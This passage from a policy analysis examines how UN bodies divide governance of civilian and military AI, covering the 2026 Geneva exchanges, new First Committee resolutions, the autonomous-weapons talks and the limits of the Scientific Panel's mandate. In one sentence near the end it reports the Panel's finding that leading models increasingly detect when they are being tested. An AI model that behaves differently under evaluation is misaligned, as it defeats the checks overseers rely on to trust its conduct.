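The resolution on nuclear command was narrower and more demanding. In it, states demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including those that integrate AI, until such weapons are eliminated. Klare describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risk of AI in nuclear command. Most nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026),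 an analysis from an Indian think tank, calls it a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by this divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The resolution allowed all member states, observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry to take part. According to UNODA's page for the meeting, the mandate was to discuss opportunities, challenges, existing proposals and next steps. UNODA was to send the First Committee a factual summary, so delegates did not have to negotiate a joint conclusion.

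The meeting was the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States did not attend. Its absence mattered for the substance of the discussion as well as the politics, because American forces had just used the technology extensively. Klare cites the Maven Smart System, which helped them identify targets in Iran during the air campaign of February to April 2026.

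Government and academic experts described how armed forces use AI for targeting and for recommending courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, which raises the risk of unintended escalation and of civilian deaths. They also worried that software errors could undermine compliance with humanitarian law. Most of the discussion was about conventional warfare, but many speakers insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

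Proposals at the session on responses ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The ban would stop an army from using AI to draw up a list of buildings to attack, whereas the pledge might allow the list as long as an officer made the final decision.

Participants did not agree on any of these options, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures, but participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the Assembly might do in the autumn. According to an analysis in Just Security, the exchanges could be the start of a more permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance would probably make one hard to establish.

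### The third resolution

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), a South Korean government article. That was at least five more votes than the committee's second resolution received a year earlier. Between the two votes, the United States stayed away from the Geneva meeting.

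The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The name suggests a more organised series of discussions than the informal exchanges in June, which is roughly what most participants in those exchanges had wanted. But the dialogue is not a treaty negotiation, and Nguyen's description of its subject still includes the word "responsible", which Russia, Iran and Mexico objected to in 2025.

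The text then went to the plenary, which had started to act on the committee's drafts by early December 2026. On 4 December, *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, described the plenary's adoption of a Chinese text on peaceful uses in the context of international security. No public report of a plenary vote on the military AI resolution had appeared by 5 December, but the plenary may have acted on it at the same time, since in 2025 it adopted more than 60 of the committee's texts in a single morning.

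In summer 2026, meanwhile, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) founded a permanent centre on AI, peace and security, with money from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its director, Robin Geiss, announced a forum on military AI that October and work on voluntary guidelines for industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The American and Russian contributions suggest that both governments object less to UN research on military AI than to an Assembly process that might produce rules. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, so it is too early to treat it as an alternative to the First Committee.

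### Autonomous weapons after November 2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons continued separately, and the mandate that the CCW's parties gave their expert group in 2023 ran out in 2026. Support for progress remained high in the General Assembly, where 163 states backed the latest resolution on the subject that autumn, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

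On 21 November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement. The Associated Press article of the same title (2026) described the result as a commitment to more talks without a firm commitment to restrain the weapons.

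The decision moves the work from collecting elements of a possible instrument to writing rules. But the parties had also left open in 2023 whether an instrument would be legally binding, and the states that oppose a treaty can still use the consensus rule to block one when the two years end in 2028.

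## 2025 and 2026: does the division leave a gap?

While the First Committee took up military AI, states kept the exclusion clause in their texts on civilian AI. They made it stricter in August 2025, when they set up two new UN bodies on AI.

### A panel and a dialogue for civilian AI

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record. World leaders had promised both the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies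 and civil society.

The first paragraph of the preamble contains the exclusion clause, in which states note that the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" are "limited to the non-military domain". *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a note from the civil society project CADE, dates one General Assembly draft to 4 June. That draft applied the limit only to the Compact. Later that month, negotiators applied it to the resolution itself, in words close to those of China's 2024 resolution. They extended it to the two bodies' activities late in the negotiations, in the draft of 17 July. This closed a loophole, because the Panel writes its own reports and its members could have argued under the previous wording that the limit covered the resolution but not their research.

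In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons and cites the clause as the reason. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain as outside its mandate, but lists the same kind of misuse by non-state actors among the subjects that need more evidence. The Panel can therefore study how a terrorist group might use software to help design a pathogen, but not how an army might.

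The same clause applies to the Dialogue, which member states scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside an existing UN summit on AI. The Dialogue's seven listed subjects include capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source software, and none is military. The two co-chairs choose the main topics, but the clause bars them from adding military AI, although a delegate could still mention it in a speech.

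### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026, the Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the work of the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian news outlets reported 42. The draft reviews the two bodies' first year and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the draft also leaves out military uses. The plenary was due to consider it in December.

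None of the reported objections concerned the exclusion of military uses. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that Moscow had removed the most disputed passages and had not meant to split the consensus on AI. He added that some states simply did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries.

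The vote on the Russian draft weakens one argument for the exclusion clause, that a text without military content can win everyone's support. The clause removes one reason to object, but states had many others in this case. A month earlier, the First Committee's resolution on military AI had received 171 votes, more than twice as many as the Russian draft. One contested text is a poor measure of general support for civilian AI governance, but it shows that a majority is not always harder to find on military AI.

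### One model in a hospital and a command post

The same AI model can fall under both sets of UN texts. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital, where doctors use it to summarise patient records and to decide which scans to read first. A year later, a defence contractor buys access to the same model and connects it to drone footage and intercepted calls. The model then lists buildings that are probably command posts, and an officer decides which to bomb.

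The civilian texts apply in the hospital. Together, resolution 78/265 and the Compact call for testing before deployment, human oversight and redress for people whom automated decisions harm. If the hospital is in a developing country, China's resolution 78/311 also encourages other states to help train its staff. The Panel can study this use and has begun to do so. Its report describes radiologists who use AI to find breast cancer earlier, and warns that people rely for diagnoses on the same general-purpose systems that clinicians use for paperwork. Governments can discuss the hospital's safeguards at the Dialogue.

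When the contractor buys access, the model stays the same, but the civilian recommendations no longer apply to this use of it and the system falls under the First Committee's resolutions. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and encourages states to exchange good practice. Since that life cycle starts before the design stage, the company's original training work arguably became part of a military system's history after the fact, even though nobody at the company had a military customer in mind at the time. No UN body has the task of following a model from civilian to military use. The Panel and the Dialogue are limited to the civilian side, which the First Committee's resolutions do not cover.

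In the command post, humanitarian law binds the officer and the state. Resolution 79/239 adds only its general call for safeguards on human judgement. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would cover the case only if the army let the software direct a drone without the officer. The "structured dialogue" that the First Committee approved in October 2026 could discuss the officer's role, but the Panel could not advise it on the subject.

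This example contains both a gap in coverage, where no UN text or body deals with a use of AI, and a gap in obligations, where a text deals with the use but requires little of states. Before December 2024, the officer's list fell into a gap in coverage. Resolution 79/239 closed most of that gap but left one in obligations. The hospital has more detailed guidance than the command post, but the binding rules for both come from treaties, customary law and national legislation.

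One remaining gap in coverage is the Panel's mandate. Another concerns users that are hard to classify, such as an intelligence agency that works for both the police and the army. Neither set of texts defines its domain, so a government could tell diplomats in each forum that the agency's software is a matter for the other forum.

### Companies that sell to both markets

Human rights groups have criticized the division. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, wrote *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* for the international law blog Opinio Juris. They argue that the division no longer matches how companies make AI. Armed forces often build on general-purpose models and buy from firms that also serve civilian customers. The digital rights group Global Partners Digital had already objected to the limit during the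 negotiations on resolution 79/325, warning in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the clause could exclude many dual-use systems with clear implications for human rights.

That warning has proved only partly right. The exclusion clause depends on how people use a system, so a hospital's model stays within the Panel's remit even if an army uses the same one. The Panel's report is mainly about general-purpose models, but it also covers autonomous AI agents and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, all of which have military counterparts.

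The harder problem is how much of what is known about a model still applies when it moves from civilian to military use. According to the Panel, evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. This supports some separation, since good results in a radiology department are weak evidence of how the same model will perform on drone footage. But a weakness in the model itself, such as a tendency to present false statements fluently, will affect both civilian and military users. People who work on military AI therefore need the civilian evidence even if they meet separately.

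Diplomats could arrange that without merging the two tracks. At the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute said that states should build on their existing governance frameworks for AI in general rather than start from scratch. The sponsors of the next First Committee resolution could, for instance, adapt the testing recommendations of resolution 78/265 to military systems. They would not have to change the exclusion clause, and governments that insist on separate forums would have less reason to object.

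The companies are harder to reach. Joris and colleagues report that most of the large technology firms in the military market took no active part in the June discussions, which dealt almost entirely with the duties of states. In its statement to the meeting, Privacy International (2026) proposed that licences and acceptable-use policies for military customers set binding minimum rules for protecting data, including data about civilians. In the example, these rules would take effect in the contract between the company and the contractor, when the model crosses from one track to the other. This is one of the more practical proposals, because a government can write these conditions into its own purchasing rules without waiting for a UN agreement.

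### Human rights law on the military side

Joris and colleagues also found that human rights received little serious attention at the June exchanges. Most delegations accepted that human rights law applies to military AI but spoke mainly about humanitarian law, mentioning privacy and freedom of expression only in passing. They also tended to treat data as a neutral technical input, although military datasets often contain faces, movements and conversations collected through mass surveillance.

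States name human rights law in the First Committee's resolutions on the military track, and treaty obligations do not depend on which committee drafts a resolution. This is the best reply to the criticism, but it does not fully answer it, because governments disagree about how far human rights law applies in war, as India's objection in 2025 showed.

But much of what matters happens before any fighting. Joris and colleagues point out that research, procurement and data collection fall within the ordinary scope of human rights law. If an army builds a target list from a register of fingerprints and photographs, the people in that register have a right to privacy whether or not the army uses the list in an armed conflict. Governments could agree on rules for such data while they still disagree about the strike itself.

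The choice of forum helps to explain why they have not done so. The UN's disarmament office convened the June meeting, and most of the speakers it invited were specialists in humanitarian law. That law requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and take precautions. The specialists therefore had the right expertise to assess the officer's decision, but not to judge whether a surveillance database was lawful in the first place. Officials from the UN human rights office spoke at side events. Organisers could invite them to the formal sessions next time, which would be far easier than moving the whole subject to another committee.

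One legal argument in the Opinio Juris article is weaker. Joris and colleagues treat paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, on AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, as a foundation that already applies to military AI, but states understood the resolution to cover only civilian AI.

Privacy International goes much further and asks states for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. An army would have to stop using the software that lists buildings. The moratorium would fill the gap in obligations more fully than any text before the Assembly, but it is unlikely to succeed. Armed forces already rely on such systems, and two of the most prominent users, the United States and Israel, did not take an active part in the June discussions.

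### What the Panel cannot study

The restriction on the Panel leaves the clearest remaining gap, because no comparable body covers military AI. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI mainly collected the views of governments and organisations. UNIDIR researches military AI and now has a permanent centre for it, but its staff are not a scientific panel appointed by the Assembly to assess the evidence.

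Much of what the Panel finds is still useful to armed forces. It concludes that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are underdeveloped. It also notes that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. A First Committee delegate can quote all of this, but cannot turn to the Panel for an assessment of evidence specific to war, such as how often officers under time pressure accept a mistaken recommendation. Military secrecy would limit such a study, but independent scientists could at least set out what the public evidence shows and what it does not cover.

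The usual defence of the restriction is that it made the Panel acceptable to everyone. The timing supports this. No state called a vote on resolution 79/325 in August 2025, but little more than three months later Israel, Russia and the United States all voted against further UN discussion of military AI. They would probably have resisted a panel with a military mandate too. Their resistance would not necessarily have prevented its creation, since the Assembly can create an expert body by majority. The sponsors gave up the military subject to keep unanimity, and it is debatable whether unanimity was worth that concession for a scientific body whose reports are not binding.

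Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide on the future of the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). States could then widen the Panel's mandate to cover military AI or ask for a separate panel on the subject. A separate panel would spare the civilian one a dispute over military secrets, but it would need its own money and members.

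### Many meetings and no permanent forum

In a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, Vestner and Cleobury discuss a different division, the one within the military discussions. The Geneva talks, the REAIM summits and the stalled American declaration each cover part of the subject, and Kenya plans to host another summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Vestner and Cleobury warn that so many separate efforts could cause confusion and a loss of momentum. They favour an open-ended working group, a temporary UN body that every state may join, with instructions to concentrate on a few topics and produce recommendations.

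The structured dialogue that the First Committee approved in October addresses part of this criticism, but it does not replace the other forums, and the overlap with the Geneva talks will last until at least 2028. Vestner and Cleobury themselves acknowledge that another body would put more strain on states. The UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and states of all sizes already struggle to take part properly.

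None of these critics asks for civilian and military AI to be negotiated in a single forum. Joris and colleagues want the military discussions to use civilian standards, and Vestner and Cleobury want to bring the military discussions together. Defenders of the present arrangement can raise a serious objection to merging civilian and military negotiations, which is that the talks might stall because the disputes over technology transfer that divided the Second Committee would be added to those over targeting.

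The risk of deadlock in a new military forum depends more on its voting rules. Russia told the June meeting that it could accept a dialogue on military AI if the dialogue worked by consensus and included the major powers. It again proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which also decides by consensus. Earlier in 2026, the United States opposed an agenda item there on emerging technologies, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

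Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join a new UN process, because each could block the result. Under majority voting, the other states could agree on recommendations without them, but those recommendations would lack the support of two of the strongest military powers they were meant to influence.
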